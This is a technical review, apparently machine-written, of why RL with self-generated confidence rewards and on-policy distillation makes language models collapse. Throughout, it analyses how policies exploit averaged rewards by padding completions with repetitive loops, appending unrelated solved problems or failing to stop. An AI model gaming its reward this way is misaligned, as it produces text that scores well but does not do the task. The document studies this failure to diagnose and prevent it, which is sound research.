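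The teacher's score plausibly still favours loops. Suppose the student gives the next token of a loop a probability of 0.9, the teacher gives it 0.99, and all the remaining probability belongs to one other token. Continuing the loop then earns an advantage of +0.1, while breaking it earns −2.3.

In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how teachers respond to loops. The share of looping completions rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training, and one student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. They then built texts with different numbers of copies of the students' loops. Sixteen copies reduced the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63 and made the teacher more certain. Under greedy decoding, the teacher continued the students' loops in 93% of cases.

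The near-zero divergence means that the average advantage is also near zero, yet *Demystifying OPD* reports large advantages. These findings can both be right if the teacher becomes confident in the next copy sooner than the student does. The teacher's score would then favour the early copies and have little effect on later ones. Measuring the advantage for each copy would settle the question, but neither paper reports this.

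*Demystifying OPD* combines two fixes in a method called Stable-OPD. One is a KL penalty for moving away from the initial student. The other trains the student on a complete reference solution to each problem alongside four of the student's own completions. The 1.5-billion-parameter student with the DeepSeek teacher had the following average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
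|---|---|
| None | 16.0 |
| Supervised training on reference solutions only | 31.9 |
| On-policy distillation | 28.0 |
| With the KL penalty | 29.7 |
| With the KL penalty and reference solutions | 35.7 |

With both fixes, truncation and repetition stayed level under the OpenThinker teacher and rose only slightly, late in training, under the DeepSeek teacher. The reference solutions accounted for most of the accuracy gain. But they also gave the student more to learn from, and the paper doesn't test them without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from preventing loops. The KL penalty may have a larger effect in other settings. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) cites an experiment in which such a penalty almost eliminated truncation.

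### What carries over to self-generated rewards

The student and teacher in on-policy distillation both predict repeated text more easily, and so does a model that scores itself. The underlying effect is therefore more general than the mechanism in *Demystifying OPD*, which the paper describes as specific to on-policy distillation. When a model scores itself, there is also no second model that might assign the first few copies a low probability.

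Averaging can also reward length in on-policy distillation. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a student can bring a negative average advantage closer to zero by writing more. If 500 tokens have a total advantage of −50, the average is −0.1, and 4,500 more tokens with advantages near zero raise it to about −0.01. This works only if the student and teacher nearly agree on the added tokens, as they do in a long loop. Padding improves average entropy in the same way.

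Self-scoring probably encourages loops more than distillation does, for two reasons. First, the distillation score subtracts the student's own log-probability, so the student cannot keep raising the score by becoming more certain. A confidence reward has no such subtraction. Second, distillation scores each token separately, so the token that starts a loop gets no credit for the predictable tokens that follow. GRPO with a confidence reward gives every token the advantage of the whole completion, so training reinforces the start of the loop as well as its continuation.

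A self-rewarding method can adopt the KL penalty unchanged, but the reference solutions rely on outside information. DeepSeek-R1 generated them, and *Demystifying OPD* kept only those with correct answers. A developer who has such solutions could use a correctness reward instead of a self-reward.

### Long completions without loops

Loops make completions longer because they leave little probability for the end-of-text token. If each next token in a loop has a probability of 0.999, all other tokens, including end-of-text, share the remaining 0.001, so the loop lasts about 1,000 tokens on average. Completions can also grow without looping. In one experiment in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), 99.4% of the trained student's completions hit the 8,000-token limit, but only 38% were severely repetitive. At least 61% therefore reached the limit without severe repetition, although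 they may have contained milder padding.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, identified a cause of length growth unrelated to repeated phrases. Some models have more than one end-of-text token, and a student may use a different one from its teacher. If the student gives its usual end token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is about −4.4 each time the student stops. In their Qwen3 experiment, the probability of the student's end token fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero. The student hardly ever sampled the teacher's end token, which had a probability of around $10^{-11}$, so it often kept writing after reaching the right answer early.

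Allowing either token to end the text made almost no difference. When Yang and colleagues scored all the end tokens as a single action, completion lengths came much closer to the teacher's. The same change reduced length inflation in Llama and Gemma models. This correction does not affect the scores of repeated phrases, so the length growth it removed must have started with the failure to stop, even though many of the overlong completions were repetitive. It did not prevent later length growth in a model called K2-Horizon.

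When a policy scores itself, the policy and the scorer always use the same token to end the text. Its completions can still grow longer without looping, as happened in INTUITOR when a policy scored by a fixed copy of the base model learned to append a solved problem.

Reducing loops doesn't necessarily remove the extra length. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that reasoning models looped less at higher temperatures but still wrote much more than they needed to. The paper attributes the looping partly to imperfect learning, since student models trained to imitate a teacher looped heavily even when the teacher rarely did. Raising the temperature reduces looping but doesn't correct those learning errors.

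Repetition can also increase without any growth in length, as in Jin and colleagues' code experiments. A model could therefore still write too much despite a penalty on repeated phrases, or still repeat itself within a length limit.

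## How training amplifies a small bias into collapse

Early in training, padded completions may be rare and earn only slightly more reward than unpadded ones. Suppose 1% of completions contain padding and each update multiplies the odds of padding by 1.05. After 50 updates about 10% of completions contain padding, after 100 updates 57%, and after 150 updates 94%. The training curves would barely change for a while and then jump.

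He et al. analysed this kind of compounding for majority voting, where the share of completions that end in the most common answer grows.

### The sharpening theorem

Their analysis starts from the expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If the reward of each completion stays fixed, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

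where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A majority-voting reward is either 1 or 0, so the optimum multiplies the probability of every completion with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. If these completions have a combined share $p$ under the reference policy, their share at the optimum is

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

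With $p = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 7.39, and $p^*$ is $2.96 / (2.96 + 0.6)$, or about 0.83. A real update moves the share only part of the way from 0.4 to 0.83, but the next vote starts from a higher share, the same answer wins again, and its share rises further. If every update reached its optimum, the share would go from 0.4 to 0.83, then 0.973, then 0.996.

By the theorem, the share converges to 1, so the policy ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start. The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that every update makes progress. In the main text, progress means only that the share rises with each update. This doesn't guarantee convergence to 1, because the share could keep rising and still level off at 0.5. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction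 of the distance to the optimum.

He et al. checked the assumptions on four mathematics problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 completions per step. The most common answer started with 7–15% of the completions. Its share rose to 18–40% by step 10, 80–91% by step 20 and at least 98.5% by step 50, and it never lost a vote. But ordinary runs use about eight completions per problem, and an answer with a 7% share will often lose a vote among eight, so the first assumption is much less certain to hold in those runs.

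The proof also resets the reference to the current policy at every step, whereas the KL penalty in GRPO uses a frozen reference. With a frozen reference, the optimum in the example would stay at 0.83 however long training lasted. Freezing the reference makes little difference at the penalty strengths people use. He and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a penalty. They also tried $\beta = 0.005$, which makes the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ equal to $e^{200}$ and puts the optimum at practically 1.

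### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about answers and doesn't restrict length, so neither length inflation nor a collapse to a few lines follows from it. In the limit, completions with the majority answer keep their initial relative probabilities. If they average 600 tokens and all other completions average 900, the overall mean falls from 780 to 600 as the others disappear, and then stays there.

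It does not predict a fall in accuracy either. If the policy settles on the starting model's majority answer to every problem, its accuracy should rise from that of single completions to that of a majority vote, which is usually higher, and then level off. He and colleagues attribute the later collapse to problems on which the majority is wrong, but the model was already getting those problems wrong most of the time.

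In one experiment, the researchers sampled completions for 1,024 problems once and kept the rewards from the first vote fixed for 1,024 updates. The voting reward reached 1, as their theorem predicts, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. The training must therefore have damaged the model's answers to problems outside the batch.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. The theorem treats each problem alone, but all problems share the model's parameters, so pushing the model toward an answer on one problem also shifts its answers to the others. In Ding's mathematical model, this shared push keeps growing as long as movement toward an answer speeds up further movement toward it, on average across the problems. Training often ends with a model that gives the same answer to every problem. When Ding removed the shared direction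 from a small Transformer trained on its own votes, the collapse disappeared, and restoring the direction brought it back.

Ding's model also concerns answers, but the reasoning may apply even better to length. Different problems have different majority answers, so their updates partly conflict. A habit such as restating the question can appear in the response to any problem, so if the reward favours it everywhere, updates from thousands of problems push the shared parameters in the same direction.

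For rewards other than voting, He and colleagues sketch a proof that requires a more probable completion to always get a higher reward. Whole-sequence probability meets this condition by definition. When it holds, training makes the favoured completion more probable, which raises its reward or at least preserves its lead. The sketch leaves out self-certainty, which they say needs a separate analysis, although they state in their abstract that all intrinsic methods sharpen the initial distribution.

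The condition also fails for averaged log-probability whenever lengths differ. A completion of 50 tokens with a total log-probability of −50 is far more probable than one of 1,000 tokens with a total of −100. But their averages are −1 and −0.1, so the less probable one gets the higher reward.

With averaged rewards, the optimum need not be a sharper version of the starting policy. In the earlier example of a 300-token solution followed by 50 copies of one sentence, the loop raised the average log-probability from −0.50 to −0.13. Under the starting policy, the version with the loop is about two billion times less likely than the plain one. The formula for the optimum shows that with a KL penalty of 0.04, the plain version is still more common by a factor of about 240,000, but with a penalty of 0.005, the looping version is more common by a factor of more than $10^{22}$.

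Their experiments on single problems do fit the idea of sharpening. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding average log-probability. In 22 cases, training made the most probable answer more probable without changing whether it was right. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

In a further test, they trained on six problems where the highest-reward completion was mostly wrong, and the model still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. They take this as evidence that sharpening can generalise even from errors. But the two test problems were the two that had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so those problems were known to respond well to this reward.

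### Tiny differences become full-sized advantages

GRPO makes the compounding worse in one respect, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four completions of one prompt all reach the correct answer and differ slightly in self-certainty:

| Self-certainty | Advantage with self-certainty as the reward | Advantage with a correctness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 24.50 | −1.34 | 0 |
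| 24.51 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 24.52 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 24.53 | +1.34 | 0 |

The four scores differ by about a tenth of a percent, but the advantages are as large as if the scores had ranged from 14 to 44. If the top completion scored a hundredth higher because it restated the question, the update reinforces the restatement as strongly as if the gap had been large.

A correctness reward stops changing the policy on a problem once the policy always solves it, and majority voting stops once all the answers agree, but a confidence reward has no such stopping point.

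The same division also weakens the KL penalty. Dividing the reward by a standard deviation of 0.01 makes the reward a hundred times larger relative to the penalty, which has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by 100. As the scores in a group become more alike, the penalty constrains the model less.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified a related problem with correctness rewards. When a model answers a question nearly always right or nearly always wrong, the rewards have a small standard deviation, so GRPO gives that question extra weight. With confidence rewards, the extra weight goes to prompts whose completions have similar confidence scores, where small accidental differences are most likely to decide the ranking.

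### How dividing by length changes the update

GRPO also averages each completion's loss over its tokens. If a 500-token completion and a 5,000-token completion both have an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.002 in the first and −0.0002 in the second, so the update discourages the longer completion's tokens a tenth as strongly. When the advantage is positive, the update boosts the shorter completion's tokens more.

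Liu and colleagues argue that this encourages correct answers to be short and wrong ones to be long, and that it may explain some of the growth in length that others had taken as a sign of better reasoning. When they removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, wrong completions did not keep getting longer. Because they removed both together, the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. They found the same weighting in several popular implementations of PPO as well as in GRPO.

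The size of this effect depends on the balance between positive and negative advantages. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that dividing by length favours short completions when a model trains only on positive examples and long ones when it trains only on negative examples. Ordinary GRPO mixes the two, and according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), their contributions roughly balance, so the effect is small. It is larger in GSPO, a variant that limits how far the probability of a whole completion can move, rather than the probability of each token.

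With a confidence reward, whether dividing by length favors long completions depends on which completions score badly. If long completions get low rewards, perhaps because a hard problem requires many uncertain steps, they persist because the penalty per token is weak. But when padding has given a long completion a high reward, the division weakens the boost to each token. So the length weighting can't be the main reason for padding under an averaged confidence reward, and it probably slows the padding.

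### Training on random rewards

Training a model on random rewards can show how much drift the algorithm causes by itself. Zhao and colleagues gave each Qwen2.5-3B completion a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's output degenerated severely.

A coin-flip reward is unrelated to the text, so on average it pushes no token's probability up or down, whatever the completion's length and whether or not the update is divided by that length. But in a group of seven completions, all the coins agree only once in 64 times, so nearly every group produces a full-sized update in an arbitrary direction, and these updates add up. Clipping can add a systematic effect when a program makes several updates from one batch, because the policy has already changed by the second update.

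Jin and colleagues ran the same control on two models in their code experiments, with much milder results. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | Correctness reward | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.1 | 17.1 | 15.5 |

On AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 27.5% with random rewards, more than with any of the four confidence rewards. Jin and colleagues conclude that optimising confidence harmed transfer to mathematics more than random rewards did. The paper does not make clear whether the scores come from the end of each run or from its best point. If they are best-point scores, they are weak evidence about collapse late in training.

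The learning rate may explain why one random-reward run collapsed and the others did not. Jin and colleagues used $1 \times 10^{-6}$, and Zhao and colleagues used at least three times that rate. At the higher rate, random noise alone may be enough to make a model collapse, so a collapse under a confidence reward does not prove that the policy exploited that reward.

The direction of the drift is better evidence that the reward causes it, rather than the algorithm. In Jin and colleagues' main comparisons, the four confidence rewards shortened completions on all three models tested, while the correctness reward kept lengths fairly stable. They do not discuss completion length under random rewards, but there is no reason to expect chance to change length in the same direction every time.

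### Truncated completions can keep their reward

A correctness reward discourages excessive length because a truncated completion usually earns nothing. A confidence reward lacks this limit because it is averaged over the generated tokens, whether or not the completion is finished.

Suppose three completions of a prompt reach the correct answer, with an average entropy of 0.5 nats. A fourth loops until it hits the length limit, with an average entropy of 0.1 nats.

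| Completion | Advantage with a correctness reward | Advantage with negative average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Three finished and correct | +0.58 each | −0.58 each |
| One loop, cut off at the limit | −1.73 | +1.73 |

Once loops are common enough to appear in most groups, training with the entropy reward makes them more common, while training with the correctness reward would remove them.

Majority voting still largely discourages excessive length, because a truncated completion normally has no answer that could match the vote. This may partly explain why majority voting avoided repetitive text in the comparison of five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, while both entropy rewards produced it.

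### A fixed scorer and one that learns

In INTUITOR the policy scores its own completions, so the scorer changes with every update. Zhao and colleagues compared this with using a fixed copy of the base model as the scorer. For this comparison they used 224 completions per update, a quarter of the number in their main runs.

With the fixed scorer, training went well until about step 100. Then the policy began padding its completions with solved problems, as described earlier, and completion length jumped while accuracy collapsed. With the updating scorer, length and accuracy stayed stable. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents the policy from exploiting the reward.

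In theory, updating the scorer could make exploitation either harder or easier. It could make exploitation harder because, if a fixed scorer gives high scores to a certain kind of text, the policy has unlimited time to find that text. But updating also creates a feedback loop that a fixed scorer lacks. As the policy produces more of some kind of text, it tends to become more certain of it, which raises the reward for that text. He et al. rely on this loop in their proof sketch.

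Later experiments with scorers that update during training are evidence against the stronger claim. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with INTUITOR and saw self-certainty rise while accuracy on MATH fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues had reported a steady improvement for the same Llama model, from 43.6% to 47.6%. Their listed settings for models of this size give 58 training steps, so they may have stopped before the decline, though other settings could also explain the difference.

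In the code experiments of Jin and colleagues, a run trained with self-certainty peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200. Completions shrank from about 7,350 tokens to under 650. Two of INTUITOR's developers, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, co-wrote the study.

Not every run declined. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with self-certainty, it reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 34.6% with a correctness reward. It kept its lead until the run ended at step 105. They had no random-reward control for this model; one would have helped to show how much of the gain came from the reward.

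Updating the scorer evidently stopped the policy from appending solved problems for as long as that one run lasted, but it does not reliably prevent a decline. It may delay one, but testing that would require comparing a fixed scorer with an updating one for several hundred steps, on more than one model.

### Rise, then fall

He and colleagues looked for settings that would avoid the decline. Their basic run used majority voting, with 64 problems per step and eight completions per problem. The model, training problems and tests were the same as in their comparison of five rewards. Accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of a run with known answers, then fell while the voting reward continued to rise.

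For each of five rewards, they varied the sampling temperature, the number of completions, the KL penalty and the number of updates per batch. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that these settings affect when a model collapses but not whether it does.

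The number of updates may explain more of the timing of the collapse than the researchers allow. When they split each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps. They blame outdated rewards, since the policy changes many times before it samples again. But 20 such steps contain 1,280 updates, about as many as the most stable run had made when it collapsed. Smaller batches also make each update noisier, so the comparison is rough.

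He and colleagues report that some runs did not collapse, including those using self-certainty with a KL penalty and those using majority voting on very small sets of problems. The starting model also made a large difference. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model trained on reasoning examples, did not fail during its run.

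The two base models that failed also started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts. This fits Ding's finding that collapse is more severe when the starting model has higher entropy and does not occur when the model is already confident.

Yet a good starting model does not protect against every reward. Jin and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in their main code experiments, where all four confidence rewards led to short-response collapse. Both the task and the reward differed, so it is unclear which caused the collapse.

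### Using the time to collapse as a test

He and colleagues measured collapse with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy (the agreement between voting rewards and correctness rewards) drops below 1%. Agreement can fall that low only if nearly every completion wins its vote with a wrong answer, so the step marks a very late stage, when the policy's completions agree on a wrong answer for almost every problem.

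Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that took longer to collapse improved more on AIME 2024 when trained with known answers. The time a model took to collapse predicted its improvement at least as well as a common alternative, which compares a model's success rate in a single attempt with its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts.

With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven models failed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The estimated total for testing all seven was 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for full training with known answers.

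The result is useful but less general than it sounds, because much of the correlation could come from the difference between two groups of models. Three models collapsed within 22 steps, and the other four lasted more than 110. He and colleagues also say that the test needs no known answers, but this contradicts their definition, because computing reward accuracy requires them. A developer without answers might instead watch for the voting reward to approach 1, but that would also happen if the model were unanimous and right.

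### When confidence stops tracking correctness

A confidence reward helps only while the model tends to be more confident in correct completions than in wrong ones. Jin and colleagues tested this after 105 training steps by sampling eight programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench v5. Training on self-certainty had raised confidence in both correct and incorrect programs, and the two groups' confidence scores overlapped more than in a model trained with a correctness reward. The other three confidence rewards had the same effect.

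Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on the 500 MATH problems, where their INTUITOR model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the model trained on known answers did. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the main INTUITOR runs on small models had only about half as many steps. Perhaps training on confidence first improves this separation and later weakens it. Measuring the separation at regular intervals in one long run would test this.

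Lu and colleagues also found that self-certainty came to vary more within each completion during INTUITOR training, in all three models they studied. Average self-certainty can then rise because some passages have become extremely predictable, even if the model is no surer of the steps that decide the answer.

A general rise in confidence does no harm by itself, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. The damage comes from losing the difference between right and wrong answers while the size of the updates stays the same. Suppose a policy scores two right and two wrong completions early in training and again much later:

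| Early self-certainty | Early answer | Late self-certainty | Late answer | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 | right | 34.9 | right | +1.24 |
| 24.7 | right | 34.7 | wrong | +0.69 |
| 24.2 | wrong | 34.2 | wrong | −0.69 |
| 24.0 | wrong | 34.0 | right | −1.24 |

The early update favours correct answers. The late update is just as strong but no longer favours correct answers over incorrect ones, so its effect depends on whatever else distinguishes the confident completions, such as a predictable passage or a missing step.

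## Why some runs grow longer and others shorter

Two research groups trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems to lower its average token entropy, and completion lengths moved in opposite directions. In Zhao and colleagues' run, completions grew longer over two passes through the data. In Zhang and colleagues' run, training broke down between steps 20 and 40, and breakdowns in their study came with a sudden, drastic drop in length. Other runs with token-averaged rewards also differ in whether completions grew or shrank.

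| Study | Model | Reward | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | Longer |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Self-certainty | Shorter |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average log-probability | Longer |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Token entropy, average log-probability | Padded with repetition |
| Jin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Four confidence rewards | Much shorter by step 100 |

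When the reward is average confidence per token, a model can raise it by adding predictable tokens, which lengthens its outputs, or by dropping uncertain ones, which shortens them. Whether outputs grow or shrink could depend on the confidence score, the model, the length of its outputs before training, the number of completions per prompt, the number of updates or the token limit. Few experiments vary one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

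The breakdowns Zhang and colleagues describe may be a separate problem. Gradients became extremely large at the same time, which suggests that the optimisation had become unstable, not that the policy had gradually learned to write less.

### Short at step 100, near the limit by step 150

Jin and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on 800,000 examples to write long reasoning. They trained it further on 6,753 competitive programming problems, using either a correctness reward from test cases or one of four token-averaged confidence rewards. Each step used 64 problems and 16 completions per problem, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. By step 100, completions had become much shorter under all four confidence rewards.

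| Measure | Step 10 | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Correctness reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per completion | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |
| Average negative log-probability | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |

Every run began with the same model, so completions in the correctness run must also have shortened by about 2,000 tokens before levelling off. That much shortening is probably useful, because a program that exceeds the length limit fails its tests. In the confidence runs, completions kept shrinking to a fifth or less of the length at which the correctness run levelled off.

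Jin and colleagues write that output length fell consistently across all settings, but their appendix contradicts this. With the same default settings, training on three of the four rewards ended with completions near the token limit. The table gives final lengths in tokens, with accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 in brackets.

| Reward | 16 completions per problem | 12 completions | 8 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
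| Self-certainty | under 650 (9.3%) | 3,000–3,200 (14.2%) | 3,000–3,200 (14.6%) |
| Token entropy | 8,100 (13.9%) | under 1,400 (12.9%) | under 1,400 (13.1%) |
| Average log-probability | 8,000 (13.9%) | 1,080 (12.5%) | 1,340 (14.1%) |
| Probability disparity | 8,180 (13.3%) | 950 (12.5%) | 1,380 (13.4%) |

The main text and the appendix probably describe the same runs at different times, since both report a peak accuracy of 16.6% around step 30 for token entropy and 15.1% around step 50 for average log-probability. If so, completions shrank to roughly 1,000 tokens by step 100 and then grew to about 8,000 by steps 150 to 170. The appendix reports that token-entropy completions grew from 7,290 to about 8,100 tokens, which would describe the start and end correctly but omit the drop in between.

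Saved models from step 105 support this reading. Their average negative log-probability was still around 0.1, while the runs that finished near the limit reached about 0.005. If the appendix instead describes separate runs, then identical settings led to opposite collapses, and chance strongly affects whether a run grows longer or shorter.

A reversal would make sense with an averaged reward. Once a model has removed most of its uncertain text, padding raises the reward more than further cutting does. A 1,000-token completion with an average negative log-probability of 0.13 has a total of 130. Padding it to 8,180 tokens with perfectly predictable text would lower the average to 0.016. The probability-disparity run reached 0.005, so its model must also have become more certain of the text it was already writing.

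Surprisingly, completions near the limit still scored 13–14%, not far below the 15.4% for the correctness reward. If most had broken off in the middle of their reasoning, hardly any would have contained a working program. More likely, the model wrote its program early and then failed to stop.

### The number of completions per problem

Jin and colleagues suggest that the direction of the collapse depends on the strength of the gradient signal, since only the runs with 16 completions per problem ended with outputs near the length limit. But the runs may also have differed in duration. With self-certainty as the reward, the runs with 12 and 8 completions lasted only 70 and 80 steps, and the paper gives no stopping points for the other rewards. If those runs stopped equally early, they ended before the reversal could happen. Sixteen completions are not enough on their own to cause maximum-length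 collapse, because 16-completion runs at two other sampling temperatures ended with short outputs.

A larger group could still bring the reversal forward. Suppose one completion in a group loops and the others have nearly equal, lower confidence. With $G$ completions, the looping one gets an advantage of

$$\hat{A}_{\text{loop}} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

which is 2.65 for a group of 8 and 3.87 for a group of 16. GRPO averages over the group, so each completion counts half as much in the larger group, but a group of 16 is also about twice as likely to include a rare loop. On balance, rare loops get about 46% more reinforcement per step with 16 completions than with 8.

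He and colleagues also found that sampling more completions per problem speeds up collapse. With majority voting, accuracy collapsed within 180 steps at 32 completions per problem and within 220 steps at 16, while runs with 8 or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. The two entropy rewards and whole-sequence probability followed the same pattern, but the number of completions barely affected self-certainty.

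They say the effect occurs because a larger group makes the majority more confident. But the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ in their theorem does not depend on group size. A simpler explanation is that larger groups make each update less noisy, so training moves faster in whatever direction the reward favours. This can help in a short run. When Zhao and colleagues doubled INTUITOR's group from 7 to 14 completions, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 61.2% to 64.4%.

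The evidence suggests that group size affects how fast runs collapse, but it does not yet show that group size affects whether completions get longer or shorter. To test the effect on length, researchers would need to run groups of 8 and 16 for the same number of steps, well past step 170, and repeat each run several times.

### Training on each batch more than once

Jin and colleagues also tried training on each batch of completions three times before sampling new ones. Because they split each batch in half, this meant six updates per step instead of two. Token entropy did worst, with completions of about 8,174 tokens and a final accuracy of 8.3%. Under probability disparity, completions had reached about 8,150 tokens by step 79, well before the end of the first pass through the problems. The default run with that reward was at a similar length at step 150.

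The number of updates alone does not seem to determine when completions start to grow. The run trained on average log-probability had made about 618 updates by step 103, compared with 340 in the default run at step 170. Yet its completions ended at 1,340 tokens, while the default run's ended near 8,000. Completions in the self-certainty run were also short at the end, and its accuracy was 9.2%.

Extra updates change the course of training, but their effect on length depends on the reward. This may be because a policy can only reinforce loops it has sampled, and repeating a batch adds updates without new samples. No experiment has tested this explanation.

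With the correctness reward, final accuracy rose from 15.4% to 17.7% with three passes per batch, and completions averaged about 3,600 tokens. That run also used a clip ratio of 10, so the gain may not come from the extra passes alone. Still, the run shows that heavy reuse of each batch does not always cause either kind of collapse.

### The choice of confidence score

The choice of confidence score has better experimental support as a cause. In the code experiments, runs trained on self-certainty never ended near the length limit, even though the default run lasted longer than those of the other three rewards. The model, data and other settings were the same, but with only one run per reward, the difference could be due to chance.

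The INTUITOR experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B point the same way, since self-certainty and average log-probability moved its completions in opposite directions although both are averages.

How scores are combined also affects length, as removing VIGOR's length correction showed. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses summed entropy as one of two rewards for shortening a model's reasoning.

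Yet the reward can't be the whole explanation, because self-certainty lengthened completions in some models and shortened them in others.

### What the model wrote before training

Training has tended to shorten completions that started long and lengthen those that started short. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's completions started at about 7,300 tokens and became shorter. Qwen2.5-1.5B's completions also started long because they contained so much repetitive nonsense, and training with INTUITOR removed much of it. Zhao and colleagues found that training with correct answers also shortened this model's completions, so the reduction was not specific to self-certainty.

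Qwen2.5-3B's completions, by contrast, grew under both INTUITOR and the correctness reward, and they grew more under INTUITOR. They hardly grew under majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's completions also lengthened steadily under INTUITOR.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the model, because Zhao and colleagues changed the prompt along with it. Only the 3B model's prompt included an instruction to stop immediately after the boxed answer. The prompt for the 7B and 14B models contained only a request for a step-by-step solution, and these models also had a different learning rate and group size.

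The task does not explain the difference either. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty on competitive programming problems, much as Jin and colleagues did with their smaller model, but the answers became more elaborate. One printed answer, from step 2, is a program with a sentence before and after it. Another, from step 50, contains a five-step plan, the program and an explanation of each function, although the task calls only for a program. Some of the planning may improve the program, but the explanation cannot, because it comes after the program is finished.

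Starting length may matter less than how length and confidence are related among completions of the same prompt. Suppose an update multiplies each completion's probability by $e^{\eta \hat{A}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. To a first approximation,

$$\text{change in mean length} \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{A}, T)$$

When longer completions tend to have higher advantages, the covariance is positive and the mean length rises. The mean length falls when shorter completions tend to have higher advantages, because the covariance is then negative. Real updates are more complicated because completions share parameters and GRPO divides each completion's loss by its length. The table shows two invented groups with negative average entropy as the reward.

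| Group | Lengths | Average entropy | Advantages | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, uncertain reasoning | 6,000; 7,000; 7,500; 8,000 | 0.9; 1.0; 1.1; 1.2 | +1.34; +0.45; −0.45; −1.34 | Falls |
| One completion carries on after its answer | 300; 350; 400; 900 | 0.50; 0.52; 0.48; 0.30 | −0.57; −0.80; −0.34; +1.71 | Rises |

A reasoning model may resemble the top row, because its longest attempts are often the ones with repeated expressions of doubt. The 7B model that started unrelated problems after answering resembles the bottom row. The sign can also change during training. Once nearly all completions are short and confident, the occasional one that fails to stop may be the most confident in its group, which would explain the reversal in the code experiments.

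*PEAR* (2025) offers some support for the top row. Across several families of reasoning models and four mathematics benchmarks, average entropy rose with completion length. But this correlation is across models and benchmarks, not among completions of the same problem, and harder problems may require both more text and more uncertain steps. None of these studies reports the correlation between length and reward within each group, although measuring it would take only a few hundred prompts and no training.

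### Base and instruction-tuned models

Zhang and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions. They used the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 128 problems per step, eight completions per problem and a KL penalty of 0.005. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500.

| Model and reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
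|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Base, token entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| Base, average log-probability | 52.4 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Instruct, token entropy | 63.6 | 61.9 | 52.4 | collapsed | collapsed |
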